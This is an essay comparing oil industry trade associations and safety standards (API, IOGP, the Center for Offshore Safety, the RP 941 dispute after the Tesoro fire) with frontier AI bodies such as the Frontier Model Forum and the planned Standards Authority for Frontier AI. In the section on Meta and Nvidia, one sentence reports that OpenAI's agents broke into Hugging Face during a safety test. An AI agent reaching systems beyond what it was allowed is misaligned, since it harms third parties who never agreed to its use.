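# Oil industry safety standards as a precedent for frontier AI industry bodies

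## The oil industry bodies and the AI developer bodies

Companies in dangerous industries often write their own safety rules. This is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry sets, checks or enforces rules on its own members. It usually runs through a trade association, which companies in one industry fund to represent their interests. Oil and gas companies have worked this way for about a century. Their associations publish technical standards on how to drill a well, weld a pipeline or test a valve, and governments have written many of these standards into law. The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) founded their own body in 2023, and in 2026 three of them began planning a more ambitious one.

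People who write about AI governance tend to compare AI with brokerage, nuclear power or aviation. The comparison with oil is less familiar, and it rests on comparing the two industries' records directly, so it is not an established finding. But the oil industry has a long record, and one of its disasters was bad enough that investigators published a detailed critique of its self-regulation.

### Four roles

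Self-regulation covers at least four jobs, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Writing standards means setting out in words what counts as safe practice. Some standards set requirements. Others only advise, and the oil industry calls many of these recommended practices, which a company has to follow only if a contract, its own policy or a law makes them binding. Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and regulators to adopt the policies that an industry body's members want. Auditing means checking whether a company does what a standard asks. A third-party audit is done against stated criteria by someone outside the company, whoever chooses and pays the auditor, and it becomes certification when the auditor's approval leads to a formal certificate. Enforcing means penalizing a company that fails the check, for example with a fine, a suspension or the loss of a licence.

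A body can do one or several of these jobs. The combination matters because an association that writes strict standards may also argue against strict regulation.

### The American Petroleum Institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API) describes itself as the US trade association for the oil and natural gas industry. Oil companies founded it in 1919 to continue their First World War cooperation in supplying the Allied forces with fuel. It is based in Washington and has more than 600 member companies, including producers, refiners, pipeline operators and equipment suppliers. Members' dues pay for much of its work, and it also earns money by selling its standards and certification services.

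API published its first standards in 1924, for pipe and threaded fittings that drillers needed to be interchangeable between suppliers. Its catalogue now has more than 800 documents, written by committees drawn largely from the industry's own engineers. Many of the early standards dealt with parts that had to fit together, and API added safety documents later. A document on how to manage a risky operation leaves far more to judgement than a thread standard, which a part either meets or does not.

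API also runs certification programmes. Under its Monogram programme, manufacturers pay for a licence to stamp the API mark on equipment, and API audits their plants before granting it. Other programmes certify individual inspectors, register company quality systems and assess pipeline operators' safety management. API campaigns on tax, trade, climate policy, permitting and access to land and seabed for drilling. The same organisation therefore writes the rules, audits companies against some of them and lobbies the government that might otherwise write its own rules.

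### The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers

API is American, though its standards are used in many countries. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) began in London in 1974 as the E&P (exploration and production) Forum. Offshore drilling was spreading through the North Sea and elsewhere, international agencies had started to write rules on marine pollution and safety at sea, and producers wanted joint representation before those agencies. IOGP is funded by fees from its members, which include the large private oil companies, many state-owned ones, service contractors and other industry associations. IOGP says they produce around two-fifths of the world's oil and gas.

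IOGP publishes guidance rather than law-like codes: good-practice reports, a short set of "life-saving rules" for workers, and common specifications that companies can use when they buy equipment. It has collected accident figures from its members since 1985 and publishes them each year. It also advocates for producers before international and European regulators. It does not audit its members and cannot punish them.

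### Deepwater Horizon and the Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico surged up into the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven workers. BP was drilling the well off Louisiana and had leased the rig from the contractor Transocean. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back the oil and gas, and the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed meant to close off a runaway well, did not seal it. The rig sank two days later, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. US government scientists put the total at about 4.9 million barrels, the largest accidental marine oil spill on record. In January 2011, a commission appointed by President Obama found management failures at BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton, criticised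 the federal regulator, and urged the industry to set up a safety institute that could police its members.

In response, API established the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) in 2011 for companies working in US waters. Its members are operators, drilling contractors and service companies, which fund it through their fees. COS publishes audit protocols, guides to good practice and an annual report on its members' safety performance. It accredits audit firms rather than sending out its own inspectors. These firms check companies' Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS), the safety programmes that federal rules have required offshore since the spill, and COS certifies companies that pass.

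COS does no lobbying of its own, but it is part of API, which lists it among its products and services. Its place within API became a point of dispute because the commission had doubted that an association with API's lobbying role could reliably judge drilling safety.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, as governments were beginning to ask what these companies' most capable models might do. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, so its structure resembles that of a small trade association. Its stated purposes are to identify good safety practice, support research and help companies and governments share information about risks.

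The Forum's publications are mostly reports and short briefs. Several cover frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. The Forum has also helped fund outside safety research, and its members have agreed to tell one another about certain vulnerabilities and threats. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the launch that the Forum would not lobby governments. The member companies lobby extensively themselves, so this separates safety work from lobbying only at the level of the association. The Forum does not audit or certify its members, and a company that ignored its reports would face no penalty.

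In oil terms the Forum is closest to IOGP, without the decades of accident statistics. The plan that followed it goes considerably further.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a law and a public regulator. It can fine a firm or bar a broker from the business under federal securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The proposed body would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. In a passage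 that appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the testing would need expensive computing power and world-class technical staff.

The proposal was well received at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised it (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Nine days after the proposal appeared, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator of this type.

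The White House considered a joint public-private body, and the fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the draft stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in any further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is consistent with 李's account.

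Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

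The reported tasks are these:

- supporting tests of models by outside parties before deployment
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the voluntary promises that individual developers have already made into specific practices
- setting the qualifications that independent auditors must have

In September the working group was still discussing whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a small testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. 李 reports that they wanted to add tests to those that CAISI runs, but that how to divide the work between the two was not settled. The group had also not decided who would lead SAFA. It was considering people including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser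 on AI until June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

FINRA's structure is easier to copy than its authority. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been specified, and without a statute a private body has only the powers its members agree to give it. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

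SAFA would not be the only body writing standards for these models. A committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute has begun work on a consensus standard on frontier AI risk, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites government, academics, civil society and industry to take part. OpenAI also supports Appia, a project that OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as a way to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Neither effort is limited to the three leading developers.

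### The companies outside the plan

Three companies are designing SAFA, but its rules could apply to many more. It would write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation, and so would in effect define "frontier". Its planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers who release open models that anyone can download and modify. Their models could fall under its standards later if they crossed the threshold. Meta is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so its absence from SAFA would narrow the group.

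Some of those outside have objected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the need for guardrails but disputed who gets to write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related charge. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, he calls the legislation that Amodei proposed at the end of November "regulatory capture", which means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Sacks's point was that large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that would put small ones out of business. His argument applies at least as well to a private body that large developers run.

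The objection is not decisive, because a capability threshold would spare small developers whose models stayed well below the frontier, and safety advocates reply that small downloadable models carry their own dangers. The objection is strongest at the drafting stage, when excluded companies cannot see or contest the criteria. API's committees are open to a far wider range of companies than SAFA's working group appears to be.

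Competition law is a further obstacle, because rivals who agree on common rules, especially on how fast to release products, risk breaking it. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation.

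### Whether SAFA has launched

There is no good evidence that SAFA had launched by early December 2026. One news-aggregation page claimed in October that the companies had formally announced it, but that claim would need confirmation from the companies, and later coverage suggests they had not. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA-style organisation among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had suggested. According to the Axios report in Ya Libnan from the same week, there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

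SAFA may have been confused with a separate voluntary accord that the leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September. Signing the accord did not create SAFA. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and asks developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute for hard law".

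The description of SAFA comes from anonymous participants in a planning group, mostly through second-hand reports, and Stan says her outlet had not verified the story. The broad outline is probably sound, since OpenAI confirmed the talks, but the details could easily change.

### Which body holds which role

| Body | Writes standards | Lobbies | Audits | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API (1919) | Yes, more than 800 | Yes | Yes, for its own certificates | Only by withdrawing a certificate or licence |
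| IOGP (1974) | Guidance and purchasing specifications | Yes, before international and European regulators | No | No |
| COS (2011) | Audit protocols and good-practice guides | No, but its parent API does | Accredits the firms that audit | Only by withdrawing an accreditation or certificate |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Good-practice reports | Said at launch that it would not; its members do | No | No |
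| SAFA (planned) | Yes, as reported | Not reported | Would set auditors' qualifications; own testing undecided | Not spelled out |

The last column is nearly empty for both industries, but the consequences differ. An American offshore operator answers to a federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which can fine it or shut down its operations without the agreement of API or COS. Frontier developers have no comparable federal regulator. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but those requirements fall well short of the power to shut down operations.

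CAISI, the nearest federal counterpart, tests models but does not license them. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent receives. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to increase the center's funding.

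## When the body that writes the standards also lobbies

API's charter gives it two purposes, according to its *Organization and Procedures for the Committee on Refinery Equipment* (2025): to advance the oil industry's interests, and to help petroleum technology develop and spread. Lobbying serves the first purpose and standards mostly serve the second. The two purposes rarely conflict over a standard for pipe threads, but they can conflict over a safety standard, because a strict one costs members money and gives regulators a ready-made rule to adopt.

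Companies that capture a standards body may write rules so loose that nobody has to change much, or so demanding that competitors cannot afford to comply. Critics accused API of writing loose rules. Critics of SAFA, the planned AI standards body, mostly say its rules would shut out competitors, although they may turn out to be too loose as well.

### How API approves a standard

API's member companies largely control which subjects get a standard. Under API's *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025), work on a standard begins with a request form that sets out the business need, the people and money required, the timetable, and the likely effect of doing nothing, including any effect on safety. A policy committee for the relevant part of the industry reviews the request, and drafting normally cannot start until the committee approves it. Only API member companies have votes on a policy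 committee. On the refinery equipment committee, each company gets one voting representative, and regulators can sit on it but cannot vote. That committee can also change or reject what its technical subcommittees send it.

Drafting is more open, because any person or organisation with a direct and material interest in the subject can join a standards committee without joining API. Technical groups within the committee write the text. The committee's voting members then ballot on it, usually over about six weeks, with one vote per company. They can approve, approve with comments, object with reasons, or abstain. The standard passes if more than half of the eligible members vote and at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are yes. An objection without reasons does not count. On a committee of 30, 11 approvals could be enough if only 16 members voted and none abstained.

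An API standards committee must record how it handled each comment and why. If it finds an objection unpersuasive, it sends the objection to all the voters, who can change their votes, and tells the objector about the right to appeal. The objector then has 15 days to appeal, down from 30 before the August 2025 edition of the procedures. Paula Watkins, who runs standards development at API, said in World Oil's *The standards development process, part 3* (2024) that reaching consensus can take several rounds of balloting. Lawyers and editors review the approved text before API publishes it, and the committee normally reconsiders it at least every five years.

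### What ANSI accreditation adds

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates the voluntary standards system in the United States and accredits organisations that write standards, including API. It audits API's process for writing standards every five years, according to World Oil's *The standards development process, part 2* (2024). ANSI's current requirements, published in January 2025 (ANSI, 2025), cover documents that a developer wants to issue as American National Standards.

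ANSI requires accredited bodies to let any materially interested party take part, without undue financial barriers. They may not require voters to belong to any organisation, and they should seek a balance of interests among producers, users and a general-interest group. The customary test of balance is that no category holds more than a third of the votes on safety standards, or a majority on other standards.

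The balance rule is less strict than it looks. ANSI describes the one-third limit as the historical criterion and can approve an alternative. A developer whose committee is out of balance has to reach out to the missing groups, but ANSI does not say that the developer must find them before proceeding. No one has to test whether one interest dominated a committee unless an affected party claims in writing that one did.

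The developer has to announce a new project in ANSI's bulletin, *Standards Action*, and people then have 30 days to comment on the plan. It later lists the draft for comment, and lists it again if the substance changes. It must try to resolve each relevant objection, reply in writing with reasons, and tell unsatisfied objectors that they can appeal. ANSI guarantees appeals only on procedure, so an objector can appeal on the ground that the committee never properly considered a technical point, but has no guaranteed appeal on the ground that the committee got the point wrong.

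API applies the one-third limit in its procedures. Its categories are usually these: operators; manufacturers and service suppliers; and general interest, which includes academics, government agencies and independent consultants. Consultants who represent a client must say so and count in the client's category. People whom API pays to work on a standard cannot vote on that work. These rules make it hard for one company to pack a committee.

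ANSI's requirements do much less about a shared interest in standards that are cheap to meet. An operator and its valve supplier fall into different categories, even though the supplier depends on the operator for income. A company's lobbying doesn't affect its category. The requirements cover how a committee reaches agreement, so a weak standard can satisfy all of them.

### The commission's verdict and API's reply

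The most serious criticism of API's double role came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) credited API with long technical expertise but found that its lobbying role compromised its reliability as a source of drilling safety standards. The commission wrote that API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make operations safer, because those rules could raise costs, and that it favoured rules that left the industry more autonomy.

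Industry officials also told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly failed to reflect the industry's best practice. One of them said the standards expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could readily achieve. The Interior Department had built many API documents into its regulations, so in the commission's view the weakness had spread through the whole federal regulatory system.

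These two claims rest on different kinds of evidence. API's lobbying is on record. It had opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule, for example, and had for years resisted mandatory safety management systems. The commission based its claim about the drift in standards on what industry figures said in meetings with it. The chapter does not compare successive editions of a standard, or API's documents with the internal rules of the more careful companies, and it does not give the number of officials who agreed.

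Testimony of this kind deserves some weight, since insiders knew how the committees worked and had no obvious reason to criticize their own association. But some may have had commercial motives. A company with strict internal rules would gain if its competitors had to bear the same costs, and after a disaster it would also want to look different from them.

According to the commission's statistics, from 2004 to 2009 workers died offshore in US waters at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests differences in regulation or safety culture, as the commission argued, but it doesn't show what effect API's standards had. The commission also found no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or on the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread, so the regulator shares the blame for those gaps.

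API responded on 11 January 2011, the day the report came out. In a statement reprinted in gCaptain's *API response to Deepwater Horizon report* (2011), API's upstream director, Erik Milito, said the commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by casting doubt on an entire industry on the basis of one incident. He welcomed the recommendation of more money for the regulator and pointed to work already under way on a new safety programme with outside auditors. On API's own site, Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, added that API had developed more than 235 exploration and production standards and that government regulations referred to 80 of them.

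Neither text addressed the charge that lobbying had compromised the standards. Milito's complaint about a single incident also overlooks much of the chapter, in which the commission listed 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 and reviewed BP's earlier accidents in Texas, Alaska and Scotland. His complaint is stronger against the "lowest common denominator" claim, which has less evidence behind it. API offered the 80 standards in regulations as a sign of quality, but the number also shows how widely a weak standard could be applied.

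### Nine firms and one standard

A safety standard might end up weak even if no one acts in bad faith. Suppose nine firms are negotiating one standard. A stricter standard costs more to follow, and each firm will vote against any standard that costs more than its limit. The limits are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 units of cost. The strictest standard that can pass depends on how many firms have to agree.

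| Rule for agreement | Firms that must accept | Strictest standard that passes | Firms that would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-thirds vote | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Simple majority | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Club of the three strictest firms, all agreeing | 3 | 8 | 6, all outside the club |

Under unanimity, the least willing firm sets the level for everyone. A two-thirds vote sets the level at 5, because the six firms with limits from 5 to 10 are enough to pass it. The club gets the strictest standard by leaving out the six firms that would have voted against it, and those firms are free to ignore it.

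API formally requires a two-thirds vote, so by this arithmetic its standards should be near the middle. A standard that "almost all" firms could meet would be set at 3, which eight of the nine accept. If API's standards were that low, the two-thirds rule alone does not explain it.

Lobbying offers one explanation. A firm may vote for a demanding document that it can later ignore, but its limit will probably fall if it expects the government to make the document binding. If every limit in the example drops by 2, the two-thirds vote yields 3 instead of 5. An association that tells legislators its members already follow good standards also needs standards that nearly all of them do follow. And it depends partly on dues from the firms that a bare two-thirds would outvote, so it has a reason to keep negotiating until they are satisfied.

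The standard also depends on which firms vote. If only the five most reluctant of the nine firms voted, four would have to approve and the standard would be 3, while if only the five strictest voted, it would be 7.

The one-third limit on each category could in principle make the standard stricter. Suppose the nine firms sit on a committee of 27 with nine suppliers and nine general-interest members. If the 18 newcomers all care about safety and would accept any standard up to 10, they have exactly the two-thirds of votes needed to pass a standard of 10 against all nine firms. But if the nine suppliers adopt their customers' limits to avoid offending them, the strictest standard that passes is 6, only one unit above what the nine firms would have agreed alone. The balance rule therefore helps if the other two categories are independent of the firms.

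Real committees are less mechanical than this example. A costly standard can be a bad one, and firms' limits are not fixed. Firms may also want stricter rules because a competitor's accident can hurt them too. The commission thought that this explained much of the improvement in aviation, where a crash by one airline frightens passengers away from all of them. A firm that expects to suffer for other firms' accidents will have a higher limit, which raises every figure in the example.

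### Who pays for the AI bodies, and what their members lobby for

The big AI developers pay for their joint bodies and for their own lobbying, as oil companies do. SAFA's membership terms were still open in late September, according to 李.

The people under discussion to run SAFA were well connected. Besides Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, they included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models' abilities, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Who could dismiss the chief executive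 matters at least as much as who gets the job, because someone whom three companies can dismiss at will will find it hard to rule against one of them.

API mostly wanted less regulation offshore, while OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that they want more regulation of frontier AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulatory body. Amodei has asked for legislation as well as the antitrust waiver, and on 30 November the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for tighter guardrails (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

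Public calls for regulation are weak evidence of what a company asks for in private, because a company can support a law in general while fighting each of its clauses. ANI's *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the executives who travelled to Washington in July to lobby the administration on AI policy. The SAFA companies also differ among themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that commits developers to common technical standards and some independent testing. Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

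No strong rule separates this lobbying from the writing of standards. The Forum's promise not to lobby does not bind its members, and the reported plans for SAFA include no such promise. A stricter separation would keep companies' policy staff out of drafting and give people from outside the industry a majority on the board. Because the White House has instructed the industry to settle standards internally first, whatever the companies write through SAFA will also be part of their argument about how much law is necessary.

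### Meta and Nvidia object

Meta and Nvidia reject the idea of a joint body. In a post on X on 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg argued that each developer already has enough reason to be careful. Users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, he wrote, so companies are starting to compete on alignment (getting a system to do what its users intend). Developers also face "significant" liability for harm, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. As proof, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait too.

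Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more diverse supply of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In July he had told *The New York Times* that developing AI under tight control would amount to abandoning American values, and he has argued for open access to the technology. He objects to a few companies setting terms for everyone else, not to outside checks.

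Jensen Huang's objection is broader. At the Dreamforce conference, he called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves and opposed regulation that might slow innovation. He also shares the view that regulation would weaken American companies against Chinese ones. His company, Nvidia, has a commercial stake because it sells chips to most of the developers that a safety body might slow down. Meta also has a stake, as a developer outside the group writing the standards.

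The oil record gives some reason to doubt that liability is enough. BP paid a $290,000 fine after a gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform in 2003, and more than $20 million in fines and restitution after its Alaskan pipeline leaked in 2006. Between those two incidents, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP still ran the Macondo well badly enough to lose control of it. Perhaps the penalties were too small for a company of BP's size, and larger ones would have worked. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But even a payment that large comes after the alleged harm.

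Competition for customers protects customers better than it protects anyone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test, Hugging Face had not chosen to use those agents. Oil spills are similar, because the people who fish in the Gulf do not choose the drilling contractor.

Both companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This looks closer to Zuckerberg's model than to the FINRA-style body that Hassabis proposed, because each company appears free to write its own standards. But Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition to the earlier White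 House draft helped to stall a body with government involvement, and Meta now faces a plan for a private one in which its three rivals have more freedom to act.

### Too weak, or strict enough to shut out rivals

The "lowest common denominator" charge could apply to SAFA even though it would start with only three members. In the nine-firm example, a club of three produces the strictest standard, but its members are the three strictest firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came together because they lead the field, and they may not be equally cautious. If three firms with limits of 4, 7 and 9 must all agree, they would settle on 4.

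SAFA starts from the promises its three planners have already made, which is another reason for concern. Turning those promises into benchmarks would be useful, since specific practices are easier to check than general promises. But it would also let the companies write down roughly what they already do and call it the industry standard. API's critics made much the same complaint about a larger group of companies.

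There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily paused testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards, which suggests that they will give something up for safety. In those cases, however, each company set the standard and judged its own model against it. SAFA has published nothing yet, so the claim that its standards will be weak is still a prediction. According to 李, one person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work, and who was sceptical of such bodies in general, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

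A developer can ignore a voluntary standard. The standard starts to exclude developers when a law, a government contract or a large customer requires compliance. In the nine-firm example, the six outsiders would then face a standard costing 8 when their limits run from 2 to 7. The firm with a limit of 7 might manage to meet it, but the firm with a limit of 2 would probably have to leave the market. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, had this sort of risk in mind when he warned that requests for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", as Fladgate reports. The risk of exclusion therefore grows if SAFA's members lobby successfully for the government to recognise their standard.

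Developers of open-weight models worry about standards they could not meet. They publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot watch how people use it or switch it off. A standard that required constant monitoring would be impossible for them to meet but routine for a company that runs its models on its own servers. The Paris call contains a similar commitment, to shut systems down when things go wrong. Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, signed it anyway, so either the commitment is loose or Mistral thinks it can be met. Cohere also signed, which fits its chief executive's view that the dispute is over who writes the rules.

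A rule that shuts out open-weight developers might be fair rather than a sign of capture, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that could help someone build a weapon. A standard is suspicious when it requires the members' own methods even though a rival could reach the same level of safety another way. Outsiders on the committee would be the most likely to notice this.

API's procedures, for all their faults, protect competitors better than any reported for SAFA. A competitor can join an API drafting committee, vote against the text, get written reasons when it loses, and appeal. The ANSI-accredited committee now working on frontier AI risk has to offer similar rights, and SAFA could seek accreditation as well. It would then have to admit companies with lower limits, which in the nine-firm example would lower the standard from 8 towards 5 or 6, unless independent members had enough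 votes to raise it again. Such members may be hard to find, because few people outside the leading companies know frontier models well enough to vote on the standard. One of the people considered as SAFA's scientific adviser already sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

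## What standards require and what they only recommend

A committee that cannot agree on a strict standard can keep the expensive measures in the document but make them optional. In the nine-firm example, a firm with a limit of 2 could vote for a document whose measures would cost 8 in total, as long as the compulsory ones cost no more than 2. The document would look strict, and all nine firms could conform to it. Accident investigators have criticised several of API's safety documents for this kind of wording, and frontier AI developers use similar wording in their own policies.

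### Shall, should and may

Standards writers give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. The preface to API's Recommended Practice 755 (RP 755), on worker fatigue, uses "shall" for "a minimum requirement in order to conform" and "should" for what is "advised but not required". The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, quoted these definitions in its *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013). "May" gives permission and usually introduces an option or helpful extra information. "Must" has no separate meaning, and according to Inspectioneering's *Reynolds Wrap Up* (2023), API's committees on refinery equipment have replaced nearly every "must" with another verb, mostly "shall".

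A company that claims to conform to a document claims only that it has done what the "shall" statements require. Inspectioneering (2014) reported that the CSB counted 27 uses of "should" and one of "shall" in RP 941, API's document on steel exposed to hot hydrogen. A refinery could disregard all 27 recommendations and still truthfully claim to conform.

In 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration told its field offices that "should" provisions in standards describe preferred practice, which is not mandatory but not completely optional. No court had ruled on that reading when the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published the paper *The Meaning of “Should”*. A company that ignores a "should" provision may have to explain why to an inspector, even though it has not broken a requirement.

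### RP 941 and the Tesoro refinery

On 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, burst and caught fire, killing seven workers. Over many years, hot hydrogen had cracked the steel from within, a process called high temperature hydrogen attack. API wrote RP 941 to help refineries prevent it. RP 941 centres on the Nelson curves, which plot temperature against hydrogen pressure for each type of steel. The industry treated a steel as safe in conditions below its curve. The exchanger's designers had chosen carbon steel in 1971 because the design temperatures fell below the carbon steel curve.

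The curve was wrong. In its *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014), the CSB estimated that some of the cracked steel had operated as much as 120 °F below the curve. It used a computer model that relied on assumptions about how deposits had built up inside the exchangers, because nobody had measured the temperatures between them. The cracks themselves were not in doubt, and laboratory tests also found them in a matching exchanger that had not burst, where one crack ran more than halfway around the shell.

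Attaching a "shall" to the curve would only have made a wrong limit compulsory. A requirement to check actual operating conditions, which RP 941 left out, would have mattered more. By the CSB's estimate, the hottest section of the exchanger sometimes ran above the curve. That should have prompted Tesoro to inspect the exchanger, but it never did. A stainless steel lining had protected this section, but the weld right next to it was one of those that failed. A required check would have given Tesoro a reason to inspect, though an inspection might have missed the damage because early cracks are hard to detect.

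In May 2014 the CSB asked API for four changes, and API published a new edition in February 2016. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* describes API's response to each request.

| What the CSB asked for | What API did in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|
| Minimum "shall" requirements to prevent the damage | Added two "shall" statements, both about heat-treating steel |
| A requirement to use more resistant materials where feasible | Added no such requirement |
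| A requirement to verify actual operating conditions | Added no requirement or method; API replied that the curves already gave the safe limits |
| A ban on carbon steel above 400 °F and 50 psia (pounds per square inch) of hydrogen | Added no ban, but drew a new curve for carbon steel without heat treatment after welding |

Tesoro had assessed the exchanger at 504 °F and 291 psia, so the proposed ban would have ruled out the steel it was made of. API's new curve was still too high to cover all the conditions in which Tesoro's exchangers had cracked. API said that the industry designs equipment with a margin of 50 °F below the curve, but it did not write that figure into the document. The margin would not have covered older equipment either. API said it kept the document's format because of its internal style guide. In July 2016 the CSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

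Tesoro had representatives at the RP 941 task group's meetings from 2011 to 2015. The CSB had asked the company to take part and marked that recommendation as acceptably completed, even though the new edition did not meet the CSB's requests. The curves also depend on companies' willingness to report failures because, as the CSB pointed out, reporting to API is voluntary.

The CSB also asked for changes to API's guidance on pipes that corrode in contact with sulphur compounds. API addressed all the issues but, as with RP 941, kept its usual "should" wording, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Script*.

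### RP 755 and tired workers

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery had been working 12-hour shifts before the explosion in March 2005, some of them for 29 days in a row. The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably made it harder for them to notice that a tower was overfilling. Neither the federal regulator nor API had published any limits on working hours. In March 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together.

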